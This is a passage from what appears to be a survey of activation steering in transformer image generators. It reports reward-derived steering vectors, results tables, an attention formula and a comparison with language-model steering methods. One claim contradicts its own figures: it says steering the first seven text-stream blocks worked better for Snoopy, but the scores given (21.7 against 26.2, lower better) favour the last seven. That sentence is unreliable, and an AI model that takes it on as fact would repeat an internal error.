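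To find the vectors, they add noise to images from the tuned model, then train the vectors until the original model, with the vectors added, estimates nearly the same velocity as the tuned one. This training doesn't use the reward. Across six tuned image models, the vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain in reward. In a study with 25 raters, the steered images were about as popular as the tuned models' images.

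The usual method, averaging the difference in activations, did much worse than training the vectors. For text rendering, it recovered 21.5 percent of the gain, while the trained vectors recovered 94.4 percent. The part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the averaged difference kept 96 percent of their effect. As with principal components in h-space, the direction in which activations differ most is not necessarily the one that changes the image.

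The next table shows the gain when only some of the trained vectors are active. Each column comes from a different scoring program, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between columns.

| Active vectors | Gain in text rendering | Gain in predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.325 | 1.416 |
| First half of the steps | 0.309 | 1.155 |
| Second half of the steps | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Pass with the prompt | 0.344 | 1.500 |
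| Pass without the prompt | −0.046 | −1.335 |
| Text stream | 0.254 | 1.310 |
| Image stream | 0.130 | 0.016 |

This is stronger evidence for early steering than the Snoopy test, because the late steps have their own trained vectors. The first 20 steps run from t = 1 to t = 0.75. If Δv were the same at every step, they would contribute a quarter of the total movement, yet they produce most of the gain. Early changes probably matter more because more of the picture is still undecided. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 vector worked better in late steps, but they had learned it at low noise.

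In a smaller test, using one vector for the whole run gave a preference gain of 1.46, almost the same as the 1.47 from using two. Yet in this model, the average change that reinforcement learning makes in the first five steps is almost perpendicular to the average change in the last five. Apparently, a shared vector can work well even when the best direction changes during the run, as long as it suits the steps that most affect the result.

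As the guidance formula predicts, vectors in the pass without the prompt push the image the wrong way when they act alone.

A constant vector can have a different effect on each prompt because attention combines it with the rest of the picture. Suppose an image token gives the share m of its attention to the text. If the keys of all text tokens move by the same vector δ, the new share m′ satisfies

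m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q·δ / √d)

where q is the image token's query and d is its length. Take m = 20 percent. If q·δ/√d is 1, the share rises to 40 percent, and if it is −1, the share falls to 8 percent. Each image token thus responds according to its own query. In a U-Net's cross-attention the same shift of the keys would do nothing, because each position attends only to text and the change cancels.

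Constant vectors do less well when the model has to learn a new subject. Meral and colleagues trained adapters for six invented people, then fitted vectors to imitate those adapters. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the original adapters' gain in facial similarity, while adapters with as many parameters as the vectors recovered 81 to 91 percent.

### What corresponds to language-model steering

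Researchers typically run a language model on prompts with and without a trait, then add the difference between the two sets' average activations to the residual stream. The three transformer studies change different parts of this method.

| | Language model | SHIFT | KANSteer | Vectors from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vector goes | Residual stream | Text stream | Image stream | Both streams |
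| Positions | Words or word fragments | A different vector for each text position | Image patches, each with its own vector | The same vector for all tokens in a stream |
| Contrast | Prompts with and without a trait | Prompts with and without a concept | Five prompts in order | Tuned and original model |
| Vectors over the run | Usually one | One for all steps | One curve for all steps | One for each half |

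Transformer image generators have a direct counterpart to a language model's residual stream, whereas U-Nets split its role between the bottleneck and the skip connections. Contrast prompts work with any model that takes text. Image generators also have an extra variable, the starting noise, which SHIFT and KANSteer control by using the same noise for every prompt in a set.

Token position in these image generators corresponds only partly to token position in a language model. In the text stream it means a place in the prompt, but in the image stream it means a place in the picture, and the model revises all places in the picture together. Wu and Summa treat the sequence of denoising steps as the counterpart of the sequence of words, although only denoising overwrites its earlier output. Ordinary text generation has no counterpart to the noise level, so a steering method designed for language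 models doesn't specify which denoising steps to steer.

Some results have been found in both image generators and language models. Butt and colleagues cite work in which a language model represents the days of the week as a circle, so no single direction leads from each day to the next. Meral and colleagues cite language-model studies in which vectors trained on a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning.

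### Which lessons from h-space carry over

The advice on step counts for symmetric injection also works well for image generators without a U-Net. Meral and colleagues fitted their preference vectors at 40 steps and reused them without rescaling at 20 and 28 steps, where the vectors still recovered at least 90 percent of the tuned model's gain.

The preference for one particular layer does not carry over to these generators. For Snoopy, steering the first seven text-stream blocks worked better than steering the last seven (21.7 against 26.2, where lower is better), and steering all 19 worked best. Butt and colleagues instead start at the last of those 19 blocks, in the image stream, because removing that block's contribution erased the attribute. Meral and colleagues found that no single group of blocks accounted for the whole gain. Searching for the right layers is therefore more useful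 here than relying on a default. Zaleska and colleagues carried out such a search in U-Nets and also tried it on a transformer called SANA.

Differences in size and training make it hard to attribute any of this to the missing U-Net. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was trained to estimate velocity instead of noise, and it takes its text tokens from T5, a more capable encoder than CLIP. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) notes that Qwen-Image uses a language model as its text encoder. Better text representations alone could make contrast prompts more effective.

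The tasks also differ, and the closest match to the h-space experiments is SHIFT's attempt to remove smiles, hats and glasses. At the highest strength, the share of images that still showed the target fell from 85 to 49 percent on average. LPIPS outside the target area rose to 0.535, a large change in a region that should have stayed the same. Bottleneck edits of faces usually preserve the background, but the results aren't directly comparable because those faces are cropped and aligned, while SHIFT edits the text stream of a model that generates whole scenes.
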